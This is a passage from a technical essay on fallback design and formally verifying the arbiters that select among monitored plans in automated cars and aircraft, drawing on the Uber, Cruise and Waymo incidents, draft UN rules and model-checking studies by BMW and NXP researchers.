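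The closest parallel in a car would be two neural networks that use the same camera images, or an AI-based checker trained on the same driving data as the planner. The language-model results are a good reason not to assume that such pairs fail independently just because different companies or teams built the two models.

### Making monitors differ

Supporters of voting and cross-checking can reply that engineers should deliberately make monitors differ instead of hoping that separate teams will produce different errors. Knight and Leveson similarly suggested that software might need techniques equivalent to those of hardware designers, who look for ways that several parts could fail together and then change the design.

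Using different types of sensors is probably the best option for perception, since low sun can blind a camera but not a radar. But a child behind a parked van may be hidden from every sensor on the car. Even with perfect detection, the car can make errors in prediction and planning. Planning errors were common in the California reports from 2021.

Different training data should help when an error comes from a gap in the data. If one network has never seen a pedestrian in a wheelchair, a network with different data may have. But two companies that collect data separately can both have very few examples of the same rare event. The measured characteristics of the language models, such as who developed them, explained only 34% to 62% of the variation in how often the models agreed on errors.

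The evidence for using different teams is weaker. A programmer with more than ten years of professional experience and a student with none, at a university 3,000 miles away, made mistakes that caused their programs to fail on the same inputs. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would probably do little to reduce correlated failures.

Calculating a value by a different method can expose an error that identical sensors share, as it did on the A320 near Perpignan. One computer calculated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another from the take-off weight and the fuel used. With two angle-of-attack sensors frozen, the results no longer matched, and a message to check the weight appeared, but the crew did not notice it. The message didn't mention the sensors, and the system had no rule for choosing a safer action when the weights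 disagreed.

### Measuring diversity before deployment

Before releasing a vehicle, designers would like to know how often its monitors will fail together. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at the level of reliability life-critical systems need.

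For example, suppose three monitors each miss 1 danger in 10,000. If they fail independently, all three miss the same danger once in a trillion. If all three share 1% of their misses, this happens about once in a million, a million times as often. A team that tested 3 million dangerous situations and found no joint misses could be 95% confident only that the joint miss rate is below 1 in a million. It could not tell whether the true rate was close to that limit or close to 1 in a trillion.

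The team also needs to know the right answer for every test. If it compares the monitors only with each other, it will count a shared miss as agreement. Knight and Leveson criticised earlier experiments for comparing programs only with each other, and they acknowledged that even their reference program could, in principle, share a fault with the 27 programs they tested.

An indirect measure might need less data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates how different the processes that produced two models were, and uses this to predict how often the models will fail together. Because some wrong options attract almost every model, it also compares each pair's shared wrong answers with those expected from the other models' answers. A similar measure for driving could help designers choose which monitors to combine, but it would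 have to predict failures on the road. A pair could also be more diverse than another without being safe enough.

Until better measurements exist, designers can assume that monitors share some misses and check how much their safety case depends on the exact share. With three of the 5% monitors and a tenth of their misses in common, the veto rule's miss rate is 0.509%. Adding a fourth monitor with the same blind spot would lower it only to 0.500%, while halving the share of common misses among the three would lower it to 0.26%.

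## When the fallback is itself dangerous

A car can crash even when a monitor correctly rejects a plan, because the fallback may also be dangerous. The veto rule therefore works best for a system that can always stop safely. A car can't stop safely in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing.

A simple inequality shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that an alarm is correct, C the harm if the system carries out a plan that really is dangerous, and F the expected harm of the fallback. If the plan is harmless whenever the alarm is false, switching to the fallback reduces the expected harm when

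pC > F, or p > F/C.

With invented harms, the alarm has to be at least this likely to be correct:

| Fallback | F | C | Lowest p that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot stops in an aisle | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Car brakes hard with another car close behind | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| Car stops on a railway crossing with a train due | 50 | 100 | 50% |

Giving every monitor a veto does little harm in the robot's case, because the robot should act on almost any alarm. The car on the crossing, however, should act only on alarms that are more likely to be right than wrong.

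Supporters of the veto can answer that the car should never get into a position where stopping is dangerous. The Simplex test, applied strictly, has this effect because it rejects any command that would leave the simple controller unable to keep the car safe. A car that follows it waits in front of the railway crossing until there is room on the other side. That works at a crossing, which is short and marked on the map, but not in the fast lane, where the car may spend several minutes without being able to stop safely.

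### Fail-safe and fail-operational systems

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it enters a safe state when something in it fails. A fail-operational system keeps performing its essential functions after a failure, though perhaps less well.

A warehouse robot can usually be fail-safe. If its computer fails, a relay cuts power to the motors, the brakes engage, and people can walk around it. An aircraft in flight has to be fail-operational because it needs lift and control until it lands.

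A car needs to be fail-operational only until it reaches a place where it can stop. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the next motorway exit is 1.2 kilometres, or one minute, away. If the backup fails on average once in 100,000 hours, the chance that it fails during that minute is about 1 in 6 million. An aircraft three hours from the nearest airport depends on its backup for 180 times as long, so the chance rises to about 1 in 33,000. The car's backup can therefore be much less durable, but it has to locate the exit and steer as well as brake.

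### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Smart Cities Dive reports that it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

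Three fallbacks could still have helped at that point:

- Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. Uber had deactivated it without fully replacing what it did.
- Braking by Uber's system. Uber had programmed the system to hold back its response for a second after detecting an emergency, in order to limit false alarms. The design also ruled out emergency braking that would only soften a crash, and left that to the operator.
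- The operator in the driver's seat. She was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, it would have hit her at about 23 mph without the braking rules, and she would have had a much better chance of surviving. The calculation assumes that the car was travelling at 19 metres per second and was about 22 metres from her when the system detected the emergency, and that it would have begun braking at 8 metres per second squared a third of a second later.

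Uber's rule allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the crash, not if it would merely make the crash less severe, so the system did almost nothing. An arbiter that compared the expected harm of each option would have braked hard.

The NTSB put the operator's distraction, rather than the braking rules, first among the causes of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the investigators that its later software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. If the company's claim is even roughly right, recognising Herzberg earlier would have helped far more than removing the one-second delay.

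After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own system was driving. The NTSB judged that this reduced the risk of testing on public roads.

### Cruise's pullover in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the crash as a side-impact collision and pulled over with her pinned underneath (Fortune, 2024), dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her.

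Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the causes, and IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises Exponent's findings. Before the first collision, the robotaxi had correctly tracked the woman and the car that hit her. It struck her because that car threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The mistake about the type of collision then led it to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors behind that decision: the system did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the robotaxi had hit her, and was wrong about the robotaxi's own position.

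The fallback logic therefore caused the dragging, but neither of the first two impacts. Cruise had given the car two reasonable fallbacks. It was meant to clear the lane after a light side impact, to protect everyone else on the road, and to stay where it was after hitting a pedestrian. But the car relied on its perception to choose between them, and its perception had just gone wrong. The car had also already stopped, so it did the additional harm by leaving a safer state for one that its designers considered safer still.

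Exponent and the law firm that reviewed Cruise's conduct were both working for Cruise, and the law firm's clients also include General Motors (Smith, 2024). The findings about the pullover are probably reliable because they count against Cruise. The finding that clears the robotaxi of blame for the earlier impact deserves more caution, and the published version of Exponent's analysis is redacted (Koopman, 2024).

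### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out hundreds of traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it may go.

Some of Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), but others froze and caused traffic jams. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Stanford CIS that the power cut had caused a spike in requests for confirmation and a backlog of cars waiting for answers. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to release them in a particular order. Stanford CIS adds that this is difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

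Stopping to request help is a reasonable fallback for one car, but it can fail when hundreds of cars need it for the same reason. Suppose ten people each deal with a request in 30 seconds, so the team answers 20 a minute. If 10 requests arrive each minute, a car rarely waits long, but if 30 arrive, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting in the road, and the next car to join the queue will wait 10 minutes.

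Waymo's cars contributed to the gridlock, but eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025) reports that the company mainly blamed the scale of the power cut and the number of unlit signals. This is plausible, because human drivers also get stuck when hundreds of lights fail. But the company benefits from this explanation, and no published figures show how much each cause contributed.

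During the power cut, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo has since begun giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross unlit junctions more decisively. If the cars now ask for confirmation less often, the queue will be shorter, but staff will no longer check some of the crossings they would have checked before.

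### When every option fails its checks

In the example of three plans and three monitors, no monitor checked the hard stop. Suppose the designers have the monitors check it too, and it fails the camera monitor's check because of the car behind. All four options have now failed at least one check, so the veto rule leaves none to choose. Designers have four main ways to deal with this.

The arbiter can choose the option with the least estimated harm. By the earlier estimates, that is "Slow down", with an expected harm of 1 compared with 3 for the hard stop. This method always produces an answer, and it would have made Uber's car brake. Its weakness is that a perception fault tends to affect the monitors and the harm estimates at the same time. If low sun has blinded the camera, its monitor may reject every plan, and harm estimates based on the same images will be unreliable. A risk calculation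 is also harder to verify than a fixed rule.

The car can also continue with the last plan that passed, much as Spieker and colleagues do to bridge brief failures. But that plan soon goes out of date. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 centimetres in a tenth of a second, and 3 metres, almost the width of a lane, in two seconds. The plan stays valid for longer if it ends in a stop that the monitor tested under worst-case assumptions. The old plan is no use if the monitors are rejecting new plans because they have just detected a new object in the old plan's path.

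Someone helping remotely may understand a scene that the software doesn't, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. But if they need 10 seconds to answer the call and make sense of the pictures, a car at 20 metres per second travels 200 metres in the meantime. Remote help is therefore useful only once the car has stopped or has a safe way of continuing. In an October 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK government distinguishes remote assistance, where a person supplies information and the car still drives itself, from remote driving, where the person takes over. It also raises the possibility of new rules for what a car must do when remote help doesn't come, as happened to Waymo's cars during the power cut.

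The last possibility is a fixed default, such as braking in a straight line. Because it ignores the surroundings, it is reliable but may be the wrong response. Still, other drivers can predict it, and it works even if the car has lost most of its sensors. The ISO standard *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) classifies minimal risk manoeuvres and sets minimum requirements for the two simplest, the straight stop and the stop within the lane.

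Stopping in a straight line can be dangerous even on an empty road. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second on a bend with a radius of 300 metres. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop, and a straight path takes it 50² / (2 × 300) ≈ 4.2 metres off course, more than the width of a lane. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres and ends up about 1 metre off course. The gentler stop is better for the driver behind but may put the car in the oncoming lane.

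The best method depends on how much time there is and what still works. A sensible design would use the last verified plan to bridge a gap of a few tenths of a second. If the gap lasts longer and the car can still perceive the road, the arbiter could pick the least harmful of a few simple manoeuvres that engineers have tested in advance. The ISO standard gives principles for deciding which type of manoeuvre a car can perform in a given situation. If perception has failed, a fixed stop is probably the only option left, and remote staff can help afterwards. This order seems reasonable, but the three crashes and stoppages above involved failures of single fallbacks, so they are not evidence of how well the combination would work.

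### Power, sensors and checks for the fallback

A fallback is useful only if it still works after the failure that stopped the main system. Suppose a car's fallback works in 99% of main-system failures, so both systems fail in the other 1%. If 5% of main-system failures instead come from a power loss that also disables the fallback, both fail in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6% of cases. Giving the fallback its own battery would remove most of that risk, while making its software more reliable would barely reduce it.

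A fallback that pulls over needs to detect the edge of the road and any cyclist beside the car. If it depends on the camera whose failure triggered it, it will pull over without detecting either. A fallback that only brakes needs much less information, which is a good reason to keep a simple stop as a backup for any more complex manoeuvre.

Engineers also have to find out whether the fallback still works, because the system may not use it for months. Suppose a car's fallback breaks on average once in 10,000 hours of driving. If engineers test it every 1,000 hours, it will be broken about 5% of the time without anyone knowing. If the car tests it at the start of each 10-hour day, that falls to about 0.05%.

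Human fallbacks need checks as well. In Tempe, the operator was distracted throughout the trip, and Uber had no adequate way to counter this. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group want stricter UN rules for cars that hand control back to a person. Their proposals of September and October 2026 would require the person to be in a position to operate the controls and respond suitably. If the person still wasn't ready when the handover time ran out, the car would have to bring itself to a low-risk state.

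The arbiter should check the fallback manoeuvre too, as long as it doesn't respond to a failed check by doing nothing. It can use the result to compare the fallback with the alternatives, or to choose between stopping in the lane and stopping on the hard shoulder.

### Leaving the fallback

How soon the car can drive on depends on why it stopped. If it braked for a ghost object that has disappeared, it can resume immediately. If a component has failed, the car needs some evidence that the component works again, since an intermittent fault may return at a worse moment.

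After a collision, the car needs much stronger evidence that the way is clear before moving. If driving over a trapped person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should stay still unless the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 1,000. Roof sensors that face outwards can hardly show that the chance is that low.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, quotes a draft UN rule requiring a car that has been in a collision to remain "stationary unless directed by a road safety agent", such as a police officer. This rule would have prevented the Cruise car from pulling over, because the car had detected a collision, even though it misidentified the type.

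The Alliance objects that the requirement seems to assume that someone will arrive quickly, which is not the case in many parts of the United States. A stationary car on a dark motorway can cause a second crash before help arrives. A later proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would clarify that people may have to move the car before they can verify the state of its driving system. It would also clarify that a road safety agent may drive the car manually, which keeps the decision to move it with a person who can look underneath.

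### What the rules require

A fallback aims for a state that standards bodies call a minimal risk condition and the UN calls a mitigated risk condition. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to two treaties.

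One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent them the draft on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The other version is a global technical regulation for a group of countries that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in this group is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and can notify the UN if it can't.

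Both versions leave manufacturers a lot of freedom over the fallback. They specify when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up, according to a guidance proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the proposed guidance, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and perhaps its hazard lights flashing. Examples of where it might stop are in the lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. The guidance was still a draft in September 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum expected to vote on it in March.

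Stopping in the fast lane is therefore not forbidden outright, so other requirements have to limit it. Consumer Reports (2026) notes that the draft global rules also require a system to be free from unreasonable safety risks and to avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises amendments from June 2026 that would require manufacturers to describe how the system responds to failures, including its fallback and any redundant or differently designed parts.

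This flexibility makes sense because no single end state would be right on every road. Stopping in the lane may be the best choice on a quiet street and the worst on a motorway. But without a required end state, the manufacturer has to argue that a particular fallback is safe enough, and the authorities have to judge whether it is. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation would prefer objective measures based on specific driving scenarios.

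Regulators can learn from experience which fallbacks are dangerous only if manufacturers report them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering body SAE pointed out a gap in draft reporting rules in April 2026. The draft required manufacturers to report a car that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed one. That requirement did not cover a car that stopped successfully but in an unsafe place, or one that came into conflict with other road users while stopping.

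## Verifying the arbiter

Every command passes through the arbiter, so an error there can cause the system to carry out a plan that every monitor correctly rejected. Adding channels doesn't prevent this, because the arbiter also chooses among them.

The arbiter's errors matter more as the monitors improve. Under the veto rule, the three independent monitors in the voting example together missed 1 dangerous plan in 8,000. If the arbiter wrongly carried out 1 in every 1,000 rejected plans, its errors would account for almost nine-tenths of the dangerous plans carried out.

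The car industry's safety standard for faults, ISO 26262, grades components from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest level. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2020) describes a BMW design in which the arbiter has to meet ASIL D, while driving on the fallback only has to meet ASIL B. The fallback drives briefly and slows the car down, but the arbiter has to work whenever something else fails.

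### Five properties

An arbiter should have at least these properties:

1. It never carries out a rejected plan while an accepted one exists.
2. It issues a command in every cycle.
3. It does not switch between plans for ever.
4. It applies each verdict only to the plan that the monitor checked.
5. It can still select a plan after any single component fails.

In the first property, "accepted" means accepted by the selection rule. Under the majority rule, a plan with one fail verdict can still be accepted.

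The fourth property, that the arbiter applies each verdict only to the plan that was checked, is easy to overlook. Suppose a planner produces a new plan every 0.1 seconds and a monitor takes 0.15 seconds to check one. By the time the verdict arrives, the arbiter has the next plan. If it applies the old verdict to the new plan, the car may follow a plan that no monitor has checked. Designers can prevent this by numbering the plans and having the arbiter ignore any verdict whose number doesn't match the current plan.

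To check such properties by computer, engineers write them in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a drone that must climb to 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command:

always (take-off command → within 40 seconds, altitude ≥ 600 feet).

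The time limit makes the rule testable. Without it, no flight recording could show that the drone had broken the rule, because the drone might still climb later. The third property has the same difficulty, since no recording can show that an arbiter would have kept switching forever, but a model checker can show this by finding a loop in which the arbiter keeps switching.

### Model checking a small arbiter

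A model checker works on a simplified description of a system, made up of states and the possible steps between them. It follows every possible step from the initial state and tests whether the required property holds. If the property fails, the checker returns the sequence of steps that led to the failure.

Suppose a car can pass a stalled van on the left or on the right. In each cycle, the monitors accept exactly one of the two plans, and the arbiter selects it. To finish passing the van, the car has to follow the same plan for three cycles in a row, and the count restarts after a switch. Real manoeuvres take much longer, but three cycles are enough to show the problem.

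The model has six states. "Left 1" means that the car has followed the left-hand plan for one cycle.

| Current state | Next state if monitors accept left | Next state if monitors accept right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Left 1 | Right 1 |
| Left 1 | Left 2 | Right 1 |
| Left 2 | Finished | Right 1 |
| Right 1 | Left 1 | Right 2 |
| Right 2 | Left 1 | Finished |

The first two properties hold, because the arbiter selects a plan in every case and it is always the accepted one. The third fails, and the checker returns this trace:

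| Cycle | Accepted plan | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Left 1 |
| 2 | Right | Right 1 |
| 3 | Left | Left 1 |

After the third cycle, the model is back in the state it reached after the first, so the same steps can repeat forever. This could happen on the road if the sensors placed the van slightly too far left in one cycle and slightly too far right in the next. The car would keep starting to steer one way and then the other while the van got closer.

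A minimum holding time solves this problem. If the arbiter has to keep each plan for three cycles, the car always finishes the first plan the arbiter selects, so the third property holds. But the first property now fails. The monitors may accept the left-hand plan in cycle 1 and reject it in cycle 2, and the arbiter then has to continue with it even though the right-hand plan is acceptable.

Continuing does no harm if the rejection is a false alarm, but if the rejection is correct, the car may follow a dangerous plan for two more cycles. At ten cycles per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, it travels 4 metres in that time. A two-second holding time could add as much as 40 metres. The Safety Shell avoids this delay by exempting safety switches from its two-second interval, but it could still switch back and forth between channels if their risk estimates alternated.

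Another solution is to limit the number of switches. Suppose the arbiter may switch twice, and a third rejection starts the fallback, which then stays in control. The car finishes a plan or starts the fallback by the seventh cycle, and the arbiter never carries out a rejected plan. But the car may stop even though one of the plans was acceptable in every cycle.

The counter increases the number of states in the model from 6 to 15. Each added variable can multiply the number of states. This problem, called state explosion, limits how much of a real arbiter engineers can check.

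### A deadlock that needed three messages

Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, applied model checking to a design from the chip maker NXP and Eindhoven University of Technology. The car has a main channel, a simpler safety channel with its own sensors and network, and an emergency channel that brakes without using any sensors. Monitors watch the components and one another, and together they put the car into one of five modes:

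- Nominal: the main channel drives normally.
- Detour: after a fault in the safety channel, the main channel drives to the nearest repair shop.
- Comfort Stop: after a fault in the main channel, the safety channel pulls over gently.
- Safe Stop: the safety channel cuts power to the main vehicle controller, in case it sends wrong commands, and stops the car quickly.
- Emergency Stop: the car brakes blindly.

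The car can move only to a more restricted mode, so it changes mode at most twice. This simple rule prevents endless switching. It suits permanent faults but would be a poor response to false alarms, since a single one could end the journey.

The design can survive some combinations of three faults. In one example, a sensor fails, and then its monitor fails before reporting the problem. A second monitor detects this and shuts down the affected software, and the safety channel begins a Comfort Stop. If the controller running that stop then fails, the second monitor brakes the car.

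The researchers described each component as a state machine in a language called mCRL2 and ran all the machines in parallel. They checked five requirements:

1. The system never reaches a deadlock, a state in which no part of it can take another step.
2. Exactly one component is in control of the car at any time, and that component is not faulty.
3. When necessary, Nominal always gives way to Detour, Comfort Stop or Safe Stop.
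4. When necessary, Detour gives way to Emergency Stop.
5. When necessary, Comfort Stop gives way to Safe Stop or Emergency Stop.

The formula for the first requirement is

[true\*]⟨true⟩true,

which means that after any sequence of actions, at least one more action is possible.

An early version of the model met all five requirements when the network could store one or two messages. When it could store three, the checker found a deadlock after running for more than ten days. That version had 215 million states.

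The deadlock began when the safety controller filled the main network with messages about a faulty sensor. The main vehicle controller then detected that the safety controller had failed and tried to send the command for Detour, but the network was full. The main controller could not read the waiting messages until it had sent its command, so the network stayed full. The researchers solved the problem by letting the main controller read messages while its command was waiting.

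The final model had over 1 billion states, and several days of checking on a powerful server showed that it met all five requirements. But the researchers had limited the network to three messages to keep the model small. The deadlock didn't appear with one or two messages, so finding none with three is only weak evidence that a network that can hold four won't deadlock.

The proof also rests on strong assumptions. Every fault is permanent and detected, mode changes are instantaneous and never fail, and the power supply and the safety channel's network never fail. The proof covers only combinations of faults that leave some mode available, and it assumes that a car is safe as soon as it starts a Safe Stop or an Emergency Stop. It therefore shows that the arbiter reaches the intended mode under these conditions, but not that blind braking is safe when a truck is close behind.

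### Two modes active at once in BMW's design

Schmid and colleagues, from BMW and the University of Stuttgart, checked a system that BMW was already testing on the road. It has two channels that can each drive the car, with separate brakes and steering. Its arbiter consists of seven state machines on different control units, which read one another's states and switch accordingly.

Each machine starts in an initial state and becomes ready once it passes its self-tests. The machines in the main channel become active when automated driving starts. If one of them fails or stops sending signals, the others shut down the affected channel and activate a fallback. The system has four modes, one normal and three fallback.

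The researchers translated the safety requirements into temporal logic and checked them with a program called NuSMV. The main requirements were:

- Automated driving starts only if every machine is ready and there has been a request to start.
- After a failure, the correct fallback is active within 200 milliseconds.
- The system does not switch back and forth between fallback modes or return to normal driving.
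- Only one mode is active at a time.

The seven machines have 30 states between them, which gives more than 6,000 possible combinations. The model also includes five communication buses and 25 signal connections. The researchers checked 48 failures individually and then every pair in both orders, since the order can affect which mode is right. Checking the 48 × 47 = 2,256 ordered pairs took seven days on an ordinary computer.

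The checker found one case in which two modes became active at once, which could happen only if a communication bus recovered from a failure at a particular moment. The researchers call the error theoretical, but if it occurred, two channels might try to control the car at the same time. They say other kinds of analysis would have missed it. The usual method, in which engineers list possible failures and work out the effect of each, can't cover the billions of sequences in which the machines might change state.

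Writing the formulas took the researchers longer than building the model, and they had to revise the formulas whenever the requirements or the design changed. Independent reviewers confirmed that the process complied with ISO 26262.

This model is simplified too. All its machines update at the same moment, unlike real separate computers, and every message arrives one step later. The model treats power, processor and network failures all as missing signals, and leaves out combinations of three or more failures. The researchers argue that letting failures begin at any time makes up for much of the simplified timing. But the one error they found depended on timing, so a more realistic model might reveal others.

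This study and the one by Fu and colleagues are good evidence that model checking can find arbiter errors that people miss. However, both arbiters respond mainly to failed components, and neither study covers how an arbiter handles working monitors that disagree about a trajectory.

### A hazard analysis of a flight test

Model checking can only find errors in what engineers have put into the model, so engineers also need a way to decide what to include. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues looked for hazards in a planned flight test before anyone had built the system. In the test, a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with a crewed one. A safety filter would correct the network's commands to prevent a collision and keep the aircraft inside a geofence, the boundary of its permitted airspace.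 A human safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

The arbiter in this design is a control selector, which sends the aircraft either the filtered commands or the pilot's. Another monitor switches the selector to the pilot's commands if the aircraft exceeds limits on values such as speed or angle of attack, or if the pilot asks for control.

The method, called STPA, examines each signal between two parts of the system. The analysts ask what would happen if the signal were wrong, missing, too early, too late, or too long or short. For the selector, this produced the following requirements, among others:

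| Problem | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The selector's switching fails | Give control to the safety pilot by default |
| No command arrives from the filter | Give control to the safety pilot and alert them |
| The selector's command is damaged on its way to the aircraft | Send it at least twice, check that it is reasonable, or both |
| The selector sends feet per second but the aircraft expects knots | Use the units and format that the aircraft expects |
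| The selector and the aircraft fall out of step | Use the same clock |

If an aircraft's software processed a command for 500 feet per second as 500 knots, the aircraft would target a speed about 69% too high. The two car studies would not reveal this error, because their models include modes and messages but no speeds.

The analysis also covers conflicts of authority. The ground station and the pilots of both aircraft can all stop the flight test. The researchers note that drawing two controllers at the same level of a diagram can reveal that the design does not specify how to reconcile their commands. They gave the wingman's safety pilot the final say on safety.

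STPA produces a list of requirements but doesn't show that a finished design meets them. Many of the requirements here rely on the safety pilot. An aircraft without a pilot would need an automatic fallback in that role, and engineers would have to verify the switch to it as well.

### Certifying the monitors first

In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues say that most of the certification work for a run-time assurance design concerns its safety monitor and its decision logic. They examine how air taxi developers could certify the monitor, but they leave the decision logic, which includes the arbiter's job, for later.

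Their monitors use RTLola, a language for writing monitors as equations over incoming data streams. For example, aircraft broadcast their own positions, but these reports can be faked, so a system that avoids other aircraft has to confirm them with a second sensor every ten seconds. Developers can write this requirement as a count of the confirmations in the last ten seconds, with an alarm if the count is zero.

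Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, requires developers to trace each requirement through to the code. With RTLola, developers translate each requirement from ordinary language into RTLola, and a compiler turns that into a program. Each requirement keeps the same identification number at every stage, so a reviewer can find the lines of code that implement it. The compiler also works out how much memory the monitor needs and checks that no equation depends on its own current result.

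Torens and colleagues argue that automatic translation makes the code comply with the RTLola version. That is true only if the compiler is correct, and they also leave formal approval of the compiler for later. Until then, people can review the generated code.

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents a tool for Copilot, another monitoring language. The tool proves that the generated program is equivalent to the original specification. The proof gives stronger evidence that a monitor does what its developers specified, but it doesn't determine what the system should do when another monitor disagrees.

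*Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026) describes monitors whose task is closer to the arbiter's. They check a system's predicted behaviours against formal requirements and filter out any that violate them. But checking every candidate within one decision cycle can take a lot of computation, and the paper leaves coordinating several overlapping monitors to future work.

### How hard each selection rule is to verify

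Three pass-or-fail monitors checking three plans can produce 2⁹ = 512 combinations of verdicts. A computer can test an arbiter on all of them in well under a second. This works for the veto rule, a majority vote or a fixed ranking of hazards, as long as the arbiter doesn't remember earlier cycles. If it does, engineers also have to check sequences of verdicts, as in the example of the stalled van.

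If each monitor returns one of 100 risk levels instead, there are 100⁹ = 10¹⁸ combinations. Checking them all at a billion tests a second would take about 32 years, so engineers have to prove the properties mathematically or group the risk levels into a few bands.

| Selection rule | What engineers can verify fairly easily | What is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | The choice for every combination of verdicts | Returning from the fallback without repeated switching |
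| Majority | The choice for every combination of verdicts | Deciding whether two trajectories match |
| Fixed ranking | The choice for every combination, and that the order has no circles | Graded scores, if small differences count as ties |
| Risk thresholds | The switching rules, if the model allows any risk estimate | Whether the thresholds and estimates are right |
| Learned scores | A simple selector around the neural network | Whether the scores are right |

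The veto has the simplest arbiter, and a majority vote on verdicts is only slightly more complicated. The ranking can be almost as simple, although in NASA's EVAA much of the difficulty is in the monitors, which calculate the consequences.

An arbiter with risk thresholds is harder to verify because it handles continuously changing numbers, timers and sometimes changing preferences. Engineers can still prove that it follows its switching rules. But the Safety Shell's designers tuned its risk threshold by hand, and a proof about the switching rules can't show that the value they chose is safe.

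Learned scores are the hardest to verify, but engineers can limit what depends on them. A small arbiter can first remove every plan that fails a required check and then use the learned scores only to rank the rest. A proof that the arbiter never chooses a removed plan can treat the scores as arbitrary numbers, so it holds however badly the neural network performs. A bad score can still lead the arbiter to choose the worst of the remaining plans.

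*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly argues that run-time decisions should rest on evidence from testing and verification rather than on a standalone confidence score. It is a research agenda, so it gives a reason to design arbiters this way but does not measure how well they would work.

An easily verified selection rule has an advantage, but it can still lead to a harmful plan. In the example of three plans and three monitors, the veto rule led to a hard stop with three times the estimated harm of slowing down, and a perfectly verified veto arbiter would make the same choice.

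### What a proof leaves open

Even a verified arbiter will carry out a dangerous plan if the monitors wrongly pass it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a partial solution, in which engineers verify the design with model checkers and then add run-time monitors that check whether the proof's assumptions still hold. Such a monitor could detect messages arriving later than the proof assumed, but it can't easily detect that every sensor has missed the same pedestrian.

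Engineers can also prove the wrong requirement. Schmid and colleagues wanted to prevent the BMW system from switching back and forth between modes. For fallback modes F1 and F2 and normal operation N, they print this formula:

always ((F1 → not F2) and (F2 → not F1) and ((F1 or F2) → not N)).

As printed, it rules out two modes at the same moment, but not a switch from one to the other a moment later. The arbiter that alternated between left and right would satisfy it, because it never follows both plans at once. To forbid a later switch from F1 to F2, the formula would have to be

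always (F1 → always not F2).

The printed formula may be a shortened version of the one they checked.

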